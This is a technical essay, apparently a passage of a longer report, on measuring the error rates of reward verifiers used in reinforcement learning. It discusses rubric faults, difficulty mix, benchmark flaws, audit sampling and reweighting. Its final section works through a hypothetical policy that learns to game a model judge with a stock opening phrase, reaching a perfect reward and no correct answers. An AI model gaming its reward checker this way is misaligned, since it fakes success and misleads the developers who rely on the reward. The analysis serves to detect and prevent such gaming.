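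No study seems to have directly tested whether experts would notice a bad rubric while grading with it. The task makes this difficult because graders decide whether an answer meets a criterion and usually have no way to record that the criterion is wrong or that an important one is missing.

The closest evidence comes from JudgmentBench, which Nagl also reviews. Practising attorneys judged answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise comparisons had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended quality order, while their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. Attorneys could evidently see differences in quality that the rubric scores didn't reflect. But the researchers created the quality levels through prompting, which changed every aspect of the answers at once, and nobody had validated the rubrics on graded answers. The study also doesn't show that the attorneys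 knew the rubrics were at fault.

It can be hard to tell the two kinds of error apart even after a clear failure. In a Polish study of an exam for a procurement appeals board, a model judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The judge may have missed the errors, or the criteria may have lacked a rule that such errors outweigh everything else. Nagl notes that nobody tested whether an explicit rule about fundamental errors would have changed the result.

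In a separate check of their rubrics, Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert review each criterion, and the expert judged 93.9 percent of them valid. That is reassuring for single criteria, but the average task has almost 18. If the disputed criteria were spread at random, about two-thirds of the tasks would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, since problems tend to cluster. This kind of review is also better at finding wrong criteria than missing ones, because the expert starts from a finished list.

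### Remedies and their evidence

Reporting error rates by field has the strongest support, because the differences are large enough to detect with small samples. If an audit includes 30 correct answers from each field and the verifier accepts 28 in mathematics and 14 in physics, the 95 percent intervals for recall are about 79 to 98 percent and 30 to 64 percent. The intervals don't overlap, so the developer can be fairly confident that recall is lower in physics. Also breaking the results down by answer format and language would help locate the cause.

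Experts from outside the group that wrote the rules should be better at spotting its assumptions, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Xu and Tao's outsider found faults that their own suite had missed, though in chat software rather than professional work. The legal and medical studies by Chen and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues don't test the idea, because in both the authors and graders came from the same national system. For the car question, the developer needs a lawyer from the country where people will use the model, since a second Chinese lawyer would add little.

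It also makes sense to have experts judge an output freely before they see the rubric. JudgmentBench suggests that free comparisons can reveal differences in quality that rubric scores miss. The order matters because, according to evidence Nagl cites, graders move towards a grade they have already seen. Rosset and colleagues' reviewers similarly moved towards the verifier's verdicts.

Free judgments are less consistent, however. In a German mock exam marked without a points scheme, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In another German study, a grading scheme reduced the spread from 5.25 to 2.94 points. A wrong scheme would also bring graders closer together, so the smaller spread doesn't prove the scheme was right. Free judgments are therefore more useful for finding suspect criteria than for setting the reward. When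 the rubric fails an answer that an expert considers good, someone should check both the rubric and the expert's judgment.

Some disputes will still remain. Nagl recommends accepting a set of grades when several are defensible, and cites a study in which model judges performed up to 31 percent worse when they were chosen by their agreement with a single forced label. The developer of a reward verifier could accept every defensible answer or leave the task out of training.

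## Tests and samples of the wrong difficulty

Even when experts agree on what counts as correct, a verifier's measured error rate depends on how hard the cases are. A developer can misjudge difficulty in two ways.

Case difficulty is how hard an output is to judge. It is wrong when the developer validates the verifier on outputs that are easier or harder to judge than those it will score in training. Task difficulty is how hard it is for the policy to produce a correct output, and it is wrong when nearly all of the policy's outputs on the chosen tasks pass or nearly all fail.

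The difficulty of solving a task doesn't always match the difficulty of checking an answer. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Most models can easily write a plausible summary of a long contract, but checking the summary means reading the contract. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks.

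### Correct answers to easy and hard problems

Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0 percent of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. The figures come from an experiment by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Variation in Verification*. They gave 15 language models problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and sampled 64 responses from each model to each problem. They measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate, split the problems into four equal groups from hardest to easiest, and examined GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct responses from each group. GPT-4o judged the responses without a reference answer.

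Suppose a developer validates this verifier on correct responses, with 90 percent from the easiest quarter and 10 percent from the hardest. The measured false-negative rate would be

0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 49.0% = 5.4%.

With the proportions reversed, it would be

0.1 × 0.6% + 0.9 × 49.0% = 44.2%.

A random sample of a policy's own outputs can easily produce the flattering mix. If the policy attempts easy and hard problems equally often and solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, nine in ten of its correct outputs will be for easy problems. The 5.4 percent figure would then be accurate for all its correct outputs combined, but nearly half of its correct outputs on hard problems would go unrewarded.

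Training can't easily do without those successes. If the policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time, about 57 percent of groups of eight outputs contain at least one correct output. If the verifier rejects 49 percent of correct outputs at random, only 34 percent of groups contain a correct output that it accepts. If it instead rejects every correct output on 49 percent of the problems, only 29 percent of groups do.

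The second pattern is plausible, because the verifiers in this study often solved the problem themselves and compared results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob can choose from have the right colour. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer. A second model checked GPT-4o's reasoning on hard problems and found a mistake in its own solution in 39.1 percent of the false negatives. That is a large share, but most of the false negatives remain unexplained.

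Some of them may not be errors. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as correct if its final answer matched the reference, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question counted as correct even though a verifier instructed to look for mistakes could reasonably reject the reasoning. Bad reference answers would also collect in the hardest quarter, since few models would match them. One of the paper's examples, with a different verifier, states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether one can infer that they are reptiles. The reference answer is "uncertain", and the verifier rejected a matching response because its own answer was "no", which many people would also give.

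The lack of a reference answer also matters, because most RLVR verifiers have one and don't need to solve the problem. For them, a case is more likely to be hard because of the form of the answer. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the experiment took place outside reinforcement learning. The figures are good evidence that an average can hide a large difference, but they don't predict how often a mathematics checker will reject correct answers to hard problems.

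The average can even hide a verifier that pushes training in the wrong direction. Suppose a question has three options, and the verifier picks a wrong one and accepts only responses that match it. It rejects every correct response. If the wrong responses are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them. J is then 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training would make the correct answer less likely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is why verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest reasoning problems.

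Wrong responses to difficult problems were not consistently harder to catch, except for two models that reason at length before answering. The model that wrote the response mattered more, and errors by stronger models were harder to detect. A developer who sorts cases only by problem difficulty could therefore still have wrong answers that are too easy to catch.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

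Medical researchers met this problem decades earlier. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, asked why many medical tests looked excellent at first and later disappointed doctors. One reason was that the early studies included too narrow a range of patients. A test that separates very sick people from healthy volunteers may do much worse on people with early disease or another illness that causes similar symptoms, a difference known as the spectrum effect.

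One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers produce. The test looked promising in patients with advanced bowel cancer, but it detected early cancers less reliably and could give a positive result in people with other diseases.

Medicine describes a test by its sensitivity, which is one minus the false-negative rate, and its specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Both change with the kinds of correct and incorrect outputs in the sample, though people often treat them as fixed properties of the test. This spectrum effect is separate from the problem described earlier, in which the share of wrong acceptances changes with the proportion of correct outputs. Balancing a validation set so that half its outputs are correct does not prevent the spectrum effect.

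### Two benchmarks for verifiers

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has an ordinary and a hard test set for verifiers that do have a reference answer. It is a different benchmark from VerifierBench, by Yin and colleagues. For the ordinary set, 22 models answered questions collected from 41 sources. At least two people judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The final ordinary set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

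For the hard set, VerifyBench-Hard, 18 models wrote about 1.45 million answers. Five models, some of which may also have written answers, then judged them. The team kept only the answers on which the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of them across fields and sources, and had people label them in the same way. Removing unsuitable cases left 1,000 answers, 291 correct and 709 incorrect.

The last row of this table is a calculation for a verifier that rejects everything. The others are the published accuracies.

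| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Math-Verify | 45.9% | 32.5% |
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |

GPT-4o scored highest on the hard set, but less than two points above what a verifier would score by rejecting everything. It could still be useful. A verifier that accepted 80 percent of the correct answers and rejected about 70 percent of the incorrect ones would get the same accuracy with a J of about 0.5, while rejecting everything gives a J of 0. Accuracy can't distinguish the two when the set is this unbalanced, so a developer needs both error rates.

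Math-Verify scored below 50 percent even on the balanced set, and only 8.6 percent on free-text answers. A checker that rejected every answer it couldn't parse would have scored about 50 percent on the balanced set. The team probably counted a missing verdict as an error whether the answer was correct or incorrect, in which case the scores partly measure how often Math-Verify returns a verdict.

The filter also determined much of the result on the hard set. When five judges split three to two, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy must be between 40 and 60 percent. The five averaged 60.6 percent in the published results, just above that range, so some of their verdicts must have changed between the filtering and the final test. Their low scores are weak evidence of how often they err on ordinary outputs. Comparing them with models outside the filter, such as GPT-4o,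 is also unfair, because the team chose cases that those five found difficult.

Disagreement also misses some hard cases. The filter removed every answer on which the five judges agreed, so any errors they shared stay hidden, as with Ray's pairs of verifiers.

The easier set may still help rule out bad verifiers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same study found that judges that were at most 81 percent accurate left a policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it.

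### Cases on which two checkers disagree

Principia VerifyBench is a smaller set built from cases where two verifiers disagreed. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested whether Math-Verify or OpenAI's o3 model was more reliable at comparing complex answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. They sampled 100 cases that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Eight people labelled 50 cases each, so every case had two labels. The team kept the 168 cases where both labels agreed, and o3 was right on 158 of them (94.05 percent).

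o3 and Math-Verify disagreed on every case, so Math-Verify was right on the 10 that o3 got wrong. The results are strong evidence for choosing o3 over Math-Verify on such answers. In one example, Math-Verify failed to match −4ni with −4in.

o3's error rate of about 6 percent applies only to outputs on which the two checkers disagreed. If they disagreed on a fifth of all outputs, and o3 was right equally often in both directions of disagreement, its errors in those cases would amount to about 1.2 percent of all outputs. Its total error rate would also include the errors that both checkers make, which the sample excludes.

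The team also dropped 32 cases because the two people disagreed or at least one was unsure. This made the benchmark cleaner but also easier, since those cases were probably among the hardest. o3's score on the original 200 would be 79 percent if it got all 32 wrong and 95 percent if it got them all right.

### How easy cases get into suites and audits

People who write wrong answers for a test suite usually start with a right answer and introduce an error. If they change the last line of a worked solution from 12 to 13, the reasoning still leads to 12, and a model judge can spot the contradiction without understanding the problem. The paper on the scientific-software verifier gives a similar warning about conspicuous changes.

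Real errors can be just as obvious. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the chance that two randomly chosen primes, each from the first six, have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted those pairs as even and gave the chance as 100 percent. The verifier rejected the answer. But strong models more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and the rest of the solution follows consistently from it. A simple editing rule can't easily produce a whole solution of that kind.

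The correct cases in a suite may also be too easy. Rewriting 1/2 as 0.5 tests whether a verifier recognizes equivalent answers, but a judge that reads the whole response may have more trouble with a valid method it doesn't expect. Authors can make a suite harder by adding cases just inside and outside a tolerance, as several did above, but those cases may not resemble the hard ones in training.

Experts who sample outputs at random will see hard ones, but they may not be able to judge them. Some proofs take hours to check. An expert who solves a problem incorrectly can also make the same mistake as GPT-4o and reject a right answer because it doesn't match their own. If the verifier rejected that answer too, the audit will count its rejection as correct.

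Leaving difficult outputs undecided is more honest, but it can bias the estimate. Suppose an audit contains 150 correct outputs from the easiest quarter and 50 from the hardest, and the verifier has the false-negative rates that Zhou and colleagues found. It would reject about 25 of the 200, or 12.7 percent. If the experts run out of time on 30 of the hard outputs and the auditors drop them, the expected rate among the remaining 170 is 6.3 percent, about half the rate for the full sample.

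Auditors can limit this by setting aside more time for hard outputs and reporting how many remain undecided at each level of difficulty. They can also calculate the error rate twice, counting the undecided cases first as correct verdicts by the verifier and then as errors, as with the 32 dropped cases above. If the two results are far apart, the audit is inconclusive.

### When one verdict is almost absent

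Poorly chosen task difficulty causes problems even if every output is easy to judge. Suppose only 4 of 200 sampled outputs are correct and the verifier rejects all 200. It agrees with the experts 98 percent of the time, but its false-negative rate is 100 percent and its kappa is 0. Even if it had accepted all four correct outputs, the evidence would be weak, because the 95 percent interval for its false-negative rate would extend to about 49 percent.

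Sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs helps, but a verifier can still look almost perfect in the audit while rejecting half of the policy's correct outputs. Suppose a policy produces 10,100 outputs on hard tasks. The verifier accepts 100, all correctly, and rejects 10,000, of which 1 percent are correct. It has rejected 100 of the 200 correct outputs, for a false-negative rate of 50 percent. An auditor who checks 100 rejections will find one mistake on average and has a 37 percent chance of finding none.

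The auditor could check many more rejections, or use a second verifier to select suspicious ones to check. The second approach also needs some random checks, because both verifiers may wrongly reject the same correct outputs. If the policy never succeeds, the auditor will need correct outputs from a stronger model or a person, and these may differ from what the policy would eventually write.

Very hard tasks also make false positives more harmful. If a policy succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts and both of the verifier's error rates are 2 percent, about two-thirds of the accepted outputs will be wrong. In GRPO, a single accepted output in a group of eight gets a weight of about +2.65, roughly twice the +1.29 that each output gets when three are accepted. So the policy learns most from an accepted output on the tasks where acceptances are least reliable. On very easy tasks, rejections are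 the least reliable, and a false negative that is the only rejection in its group gets −2.65.

Developers often remove tasks that produce no learning signal. The training method DAPO drops groups in which every output gets the same reward, according to Gupta and Joshi. This saves computing time, but verifier errors can let these tasks through. On an impossible task, a verifier with a 2 percent false-positive rate would accept at least one output in about 15 percent of groups of eight. Those groups would stay in training, even though every accepted output in them would be wrong.

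### Broken tasks that look hard

If a policy fails a task in all 64 attempts, the task may be impossible, or the policy may succeed up to about 4.6 percent of the time and have been unlucky. A pass rate can't distinguish a broken task from a hard one. The audits of computer-use benchmarks found broken tasks among failed runs, and broken software tasks are also confused with hard ones.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up set of 500 software tasks. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent) had flawed tests or instructions. The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation. In one task, the tests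 called a new function by a name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

A suite that checks only the known good patch would not find this fault, because the patch uses the required name. A tester would need a second correct solution written independently of the first. An expert can find the mismatch directly by comparing the tests with the instructions.

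The 59.4 percent figure covers only the 138 audited tasks, which o3 did not solve consistently. Tests that reject correct solutions make a task harder to pass, so choosing tasks that a model often fails also selects for such tests. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82/500, or 16.4 percent. It would reach 59.4 percent only if faults were just as common among the tasks that o3 solved consistently, which seems unlikely for faults of this kind. Tests that accept wrong solutions, by contrast, make a task easier to pass, so they are more likely to be among the 362 tasks that the audit left out.

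In July 2026, OpenAI reported that about 30 percent of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, were flawed. This figure is not directly comparable with the 59.4 percent for the older set, because the 30 percent is a share of the whole benchmark and the 59.4 percent is a share of often-failed tasks only. As a share of the whole benchmark, at least 16.4 percent of the older set's tasks are flawed, so its rate could be lower or higher than the newer set's.

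For tasks with a single final answer, the policy's own attempts can help identify the broken ones. Zhou and colleagues tested a way to estimate difficulty without knowing the right answers. They sampled K = 8 solutions to each problem and calculated

difficulty = −(Σ p log p) / log K,

where p is the share of solutions that gave a particular answer and the sum covers all the different answers. The result is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all eight differ. They didn't use this score to find broken tasks, but a developer could compare it with the pass rate. If the policy gives the same answer eight times and the verifier rejects it every time, the pass rate suggests a very hard problem and the score suggests an easy one. The policy may be repeating a common mistake, or the reference answer may be wrong. Either way, an expert should look at it before the developer labels the task "hard".

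To estimate the share of broken tasks in a whole benchmark, auditors also need a random sample of the tasks that models solve. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers had checked 100 of the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 10 with faults. That would suggest about 36 faulty tasks in that group. Adding the 82 already found would give about 118, or 24 percent of the benchmark.

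## Task distributions that do not match the verifier's use

Validation outputs can differ from the outputs a verifier will score in subject, answer format, the model that produced them, and the source of the tasks, as well as in difficulty. If the verifier handles some kinds of output better than others, its overall error rate changes with the mix, even if the verifier stays the same. An error rate therefore describes a verifier's performance on a particular set of tasks and outputs.

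### The error rate as a weighted sum

Suppose a developer sorts outputs into types, numbered k = 1, 2 and so on. The overall false-negative rate is then

Σ w_k f_k

where f_k is the verifier's false-negative rate on type k, and w_k is the share of all correct outputs that belong to that type. The same formula gives the false-positive rate if f_k is the false-positive rate on type k and w_k is the share of all incorrect outputs.

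In Huang and colleagues' tests, Math-Verify rejected 7 percent of correct answers in mathematics and 53 percent in the broader collection. Qwen-Math rejected 8 percent and 42 percent. The table shows each checker's overall false-negative rate on two mixes of those answers.

| Share of correct answers from mathematics | Math-Verify | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 43.8% | 35.2% |

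A developer who validated Math-Verify on the mostly mathematical mix and then trained on the other mix would lose almost five times as many correct answers as expected. The developer would also have picked the wrong checker, because Math-Verify performs better only when more than about 92 percent of the correct answers come from mathematics.

The weights are shares of correct outputs, which can differ from shares of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are mathematics, and the policy solves 80 percent of those but only 40 percent of the rest. Two-thirds of its correct answers are then on mathematics tasks, and Math-Verify's overall false-negative rate is about 22 percent. If training raises the policy's success on the other tasks to 80 percent, the overall rate rises to 30 percent, even though the checker's false-negative rate on each type of task is unchanged.

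An audit also has a mix of tasks, which sometimes reflects only the auditors' quotas. Dong and colleagues took 20 failed runs from each of three OSWorld agents and 24 or 25 from each of the four web benchmarks, then set eight of these runs aside for practice. Their finding that 15.3 percent of the rejections were wrong depends on those numbers. Without WorkArena's office forms, where they found no wrong verdicts, it would be 18.3 percent. Neither figure would be of much use to a company whose agents only filled in office forms.

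### Tests drawn from expected use and tests aimed at faults

Software testers have long disagreed about whether test cases should resemble normal use. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) argued that they should, and that testers should start from an operational profile, a list of the system's operations with the probability that each will occur in use. Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives the example of a call-forwarding service at AT&T. The team had 500 test cases to allocate and gave 85 of them, or 17 percent, to processing fax calls. They followed the profile when running the tests but adjusted it for critical operations.

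Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, give three main arguments for drawing tests from a program's expected use. Such tests tend to expose the most frequent failures first, so repairs go where users will benefit most. They also support a direct estimate of reliability. If 5 of 500 randomly drawn cases fail, the estimated failure rate is roughly 1 percent of uses, whereas hand-picked cases would not support such an estimate. Finally, this kind of testing is easier to automate, so testers can run more tests than they could by hand.

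Musa reports that customers found a tenth as many problems in a telephone switch after AT&T adopted his methods. The reduction is large, but it comes from comparing two releases of one product. The methods also included much more than operational profiles, and Musa was their leading advocate.

Most testers instead looked for faults directly, by trying boundary values, unusual inputs and heavy loads. They argued that experienced testers know where programs tend to break, and that relying on normal use to reveal failures wastes tests on inputs that work. But some supporters of the Cleanroom method stopped hunting for faults almost entirely, and one critic wrote that this led to false confidence.

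Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared the two approaches mathematically. They call them operational testing and debug testing, and they judge each by how often the program fails after testers have repaired everything they found. Suppose the program has one fault, meaning here a set of failing inputs that a single repair fixes. The fault affects a share q of normal uses, and each debug test has a chance d of triggering it. After T tests, the expected failure probability is

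q(1 − q)^T with operational testing, and

q(1 − d)^T with debug testing.

Debug testing is better exactly when d is greater than q. If the budget allows T_D debug tests or T_O operational tests, and d and q are both small, debug testing is better when d × T_D is greater than q × T_O.

When a program has several faults, each has its own q and d, and the expected failure probability is the sum of these terms. A testing method can therefore find more faults and still leave a worse program. Suppose one fault affects 1 percent of uses and ten others each affect one use in a million. Each debug test has a 5 percent chance of triggering each tiny fault but only a 0.1 percent chance of triggering the large one. After 100 debug tests, the testers will probably have repaired all ten tiny faults, but the expected failure probability will have fallen only from 1.0 to 0.9 percent. After 100 operational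 tests, they will probably have repaired at most one fault, but the expected failure probability will have fallen to 0.37 percent. Frankl and colleagues call this situation the "debugger's nightmare".

Which method is better can also depend on the budget. In one example, one fault affects one use in 1,000 and 19 others each affect one in 10,000. The debug tests are good at finding the first fault but almost never find the others.

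| Tests run | Failure probability after operational testing | After debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.250% | 0.226% |
| 1,318 | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.19% |

Debug testing improves reliability more when testers guess well about which faults cause the most failures, or when the remaining faults are too rare to appear in a random sample. Operational testing does better when those guesses are poor and the important faults are fairly common. For software that must almost never fail, Frankl and colleagues think only debug testing has a realistic chance of finding the remaining faults, but it can't show that testers have found them.

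### How far this applies to suites and audits

A test suite resembles debug testing, and an audit of randomly drawn outputs resembles operational testing. The resemblance is only partial because the older dispute is about how to choose cases, not who decides the right verdict. Musa's testers wrote their cases, and a developer can likewise write a suite that uses each notation as often as the policy's answers do. Experts can also audit outputs chosen because they look suspicious.

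The comparison of budgets carries over best. Suppose an error affects one output in 1,000. An audit of 200 outputs will find 0.2 examples on average, while a suite of 5,000 automated cases, each with a one in 10,000 chance of triggering the error, will find 0.5. Because automated cases are cheap, a suite can include enough of them to find more examples than an audit, even if each case is much less likely to expose the error. But if the suite's author never thought of the kind of input that triggers the error, that chance is zero and adding cases won't help. The calculation also treats cases as independent, but Abrich's variants of a single task nearly always received the same verdict.

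Other assumptions fit verifiers less well. Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure. An expert who notices only 70 percent of the verifier's errors would find about as many in 200 outputs as a perfect expert would in 140. Frankl and colleagues also assume that a repair never causes new failures, but the repair to the 3D shape comparison described earlier may have made it reject correct shapes.

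The analysis measures a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, and it holds those frequencies fixed. A rare false positive can matter more than its frequency suggests if the policy learns to trigger it. So the analysis is useful for deciding where to spend effort before training, but it doesn't predict how much harm an error will do during training.

### Real outputs from the wrong population

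The real outputs in an audit may differ from those the verifier will be used on. All the problems in the counterexample audit had a confirmed counterexample, while about 66 percent of those used in reinforcement learning had no confirmed counterexample. This difference probably affects the verdict more than subject does, and the audit was representative only by subject. Group theory supplied 33 percent of the audited proposals and 37 percent of the training problems for which Zouak and colleagues give a breakdown, and the shares for real analysis were 8 and 7 percent.

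The choice of models also matters, because different models write different answers. Of the 177 proposals, 31 came from models trained only to imitate examples, and 146 from models also trained with reinforcement learning. In Lù and colleagues' audit, the rules understated some models' success far more than others', so an audit of one model's outputs may not predict how accurate the verifier will be on another's.

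A verifier's accuracy can change when the outputs come from a different source, even if the tasks are the same. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a system called GE-Sim 2.0, whose developers tested one verifier on video recorded from robots and on video from a world model, which generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to. The verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two. Because the tasks were the same, the developers attribute the difference to visual flaws in the generated video.

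For each of 13 datasets and evaluation systems, Wan and colleagues also checked whether anyone had measured the verifier's errors on the kind of data it judges. Nobody had done so for two of them, both of which use a model to judge generated video.

### Sampling by verdict

Auditors who select outputs by the verifier's verdict also change the mix of outputs, and the correction for this depends on a, the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts. The table shows this correction for the counterexample audit, in which 2 of 101 acceptances and 2 of 76 rejections were wrong.

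| Share of outputs accepted | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| 43% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 0.3% |

The 43 percent row is closest to the study itself, because 43 percent is the average success rate of the three training configurations over four seeds. The false-positive rate in the 90 percent row looks high because so few of the outputs are incorrect. Out of 1,000 outputs, the verifier would accept 900, of which about 18 would be wrong, and correctly reject about 97. The false-positive rate is therefore about 18 out of 115 incorrect outputs. This rate is very uncertain because the sample contains only two wrong acceptances. Using the 95 percent interval for the share of wrong acceptances, the row's 15.5 percent could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 percent.

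Every row of the table assumes that the share of errors within each verdict stays fixed. This assumption is safe, apart from sampling error, if the auditors sampled at random within each verdict and measured the acceptance rate a on the same pool of outputs. It is doubtful if a comes from another policy. Suppose the verifier accepts 90 percent of a new policy's outputs because that policy solves more problems. A smaller share of its outputs is wrong, so a smaller share of acceptances should be wrong too. If the verifier kept its error rates from the 50 percent row, only about 0.2 percent of acceptances would be wrong, and the false-positive rate would be 2.0 percent rather than the 15.5 percent that the fixed-share assumption gives.

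But acceptances might also have risen because the new policy was exploiting a flaw in the verifier. In that case a larger share of them would be wrong, possibly more than 15.5 percent. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a fresh audit.

An audit of rejections alone cannot establish either the false-positive rate or the false-negative rate. Suppose a benchmark's scripts reject 700 of 1,000 runs, and 10.7 percent of those rejections are false negatives, the share Dong and colleagues found. The scripts have then rejected about 75 successful runs. If all 300 accepted runs were successful, the false-positive rate is zero and the false-negative rate is 20 percent. If 100 of the 300 had actually failed, the false-positive rate is about 14 percent and the false-negative rate is about 27 percent. The rejected runs are the same in both cases. A developer who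 checks only rewarded outputs for signs of cheating, by contrast, will never see the correct outputs that the verifier rejected.

### Matching the sample to expected use

The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) recommends describing the whole population before testing, including its rare and exceptional members. For a verifier, this means listing the task types and answer formats it will grade. It also means recording the type, source, model and verdict for every output in the sample, because nobody can reweight the results later without them.

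Developers training a policy have better information about usage than Musa's testers, who often had to estimate it from business plans or earlier releases. The developers choose the training tasks, and their logs record what the policy writes and how often the verifier accepts it.

The auditors can then stratify, which means drawing a set number of outputs from each type. Suppose a verifier meets three types.

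| Type | Share of outputs | Wrong verdicts | Proportional sample | Equal sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 2% | 270 | 100 |
| Less common | 9% | 10% | 27 | 100 |
| Rare | 1% | 40% | 3 | 100 |

The verifier is wrong on 3.1 percent of all outputs, but the equal sample would contain about 52 wrong verdicts in 300, or 17.3 percent. To correct for this, the auditors need to weight each type by its share of outputs. The weighted estimate is slightly less precise than the proportional sample's, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.0. However, the auditors see 100 rare outputs instead of three, so they are very likely to notice that the verifier does badly on them. If they also sample by verdict, they need a weight for each combination of type and verdict.

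Part of every sample should be drawn at random, regardless of type, because the list of types may be incomplete. If 60 randomly drawn outputs all fit the list, types missing from it probably make up less than about 5 percent of outputs. The random part also helps check the weights.

When the mix of types changes, a developer who has kept separate error rates for each type can estimate the new overall rate by reweighting the old ones, as in the table of Math-Verify and Qwen-Math. Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* proposes a similar way to update a reliability estimate for ordinary software when its usage changes. Reweighting works only if the outputs within each type stay similar from one dataset to the next. A type called "physics" might contain mostly numbers in one dataset and mostly sentences in another, or problems of very different difficulty.

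The weights will never be exact. Musa argues that even an inaccurate profile is far better than none, which seems right when error rates are similar across types. If the rates are 7 and 8 percent, shifting 10 points of weight from one type to the other changes the overall error rate by only 0.1 points. If they are 7 and 53 percent, the same shift changes it by 4.6 points, so the developer should count the types carefully.

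Test suites are better than audits for output types too rare to sample. An audit will almost certainly miss a type that makes up one output in 10,000, but someone who knows about the type can write 100 cases in an afternoon. The verifier's error rate on those cases can go into the weighted sum if they resemble what the policy writes. Otherwise, the cases can still expose faults, but they don't show how often the verifier will be wrong.

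### Task types missing from the sample

Weighting can correct the proportions of task types in a sample, but it can't supply an error rate for a type the sample doesn't include. It also can't correct mistakes in the experts' judgments, and it gives more influence to mistakes on heavily weighted types.

The counterexample audit shows how much a missing type can matter. At an acceptance rate of 43 percent, its results imply that about 2.3 percent of verdicts are wrong on problems with a confirmed counterexample. These make up 34 percent of the training problems, and the policy answered every problem equally often. If x is the share of wrong verdicts on the other 66 percent, the share for training as a whole is

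0.34 × 2.3% + 0.66 × x.

This is 2.3 percent if x is 2.3 percent, 7.4 percent if x is 10 percent, and about 21 percent if x is 30 percent. The higher values are possible because more of these conjectures may still be true. Reweighting the 177 judgments can't narrow the range.

A small extra audit could estimate x, the share of wrong verdicts on answers to problems without a confirmed counterexample. Suppose an expert judged 50 of these answers, drawn at random, and found five wrong verdicts. The 95 percent interval for x would be about 4 to 21 percent, and the share of wrong verdicts in the whole training set would probably be between about 4 and 15 percent.

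## Errors that appear when a model is trained against the verifier

A verifier's error rate on a validation sample can go out of date even if the sample has the right mix of tasks, because training changes the policy's outputs. Each update makes accepted outputs more common, including those the verifier should have rejected. A type of false positive that was rare before training can therefore come to account for most of the reward, even if the verifier stays the same.

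### One group of outputs at three points in training

Suppose a model judge accepts any response that opens with a certain phrase, even if the answer is wrong, and makes no other mistakes. At first the policy solves about a quarter of its tasks and rarely uses the phrase. The table shows a typical group of eight outputs at three points in training, with weights from the GRPO formula.

| Point in training | Correct | Wrong, with phrase | Wrong, without phrase | Weight if accepted | Weight if rejected | False-positive rate |
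|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 1 | 5 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 17% |
| Middle | 2 | 4 | 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 67% |
| Late | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | none rejected | 100% |

The phrase gets a reward on every task, while a real attempt gets one on about a quarter of them, so training favours the phrase. In the late group every weight is zero, so the policy stops learning. By then it has a perfect reward and no correct answers. The policy might instead have added the phrase to good solutions, and its accuracy would then have stalled rather than collapsed.

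The change can be fast. If each update multiplied the odds of the phrase appearing by 1.1, a phrase that starts in one output in 10,000 would appear in 58 percent of outputs after 100 updates. Real growth is less smooth, because an update can reinforce the phrase only if it appears in that update's outputs. With 256 outputs per update, a phrase that rare would at first appear in about one update in 39, so many rare errors probably never become common.

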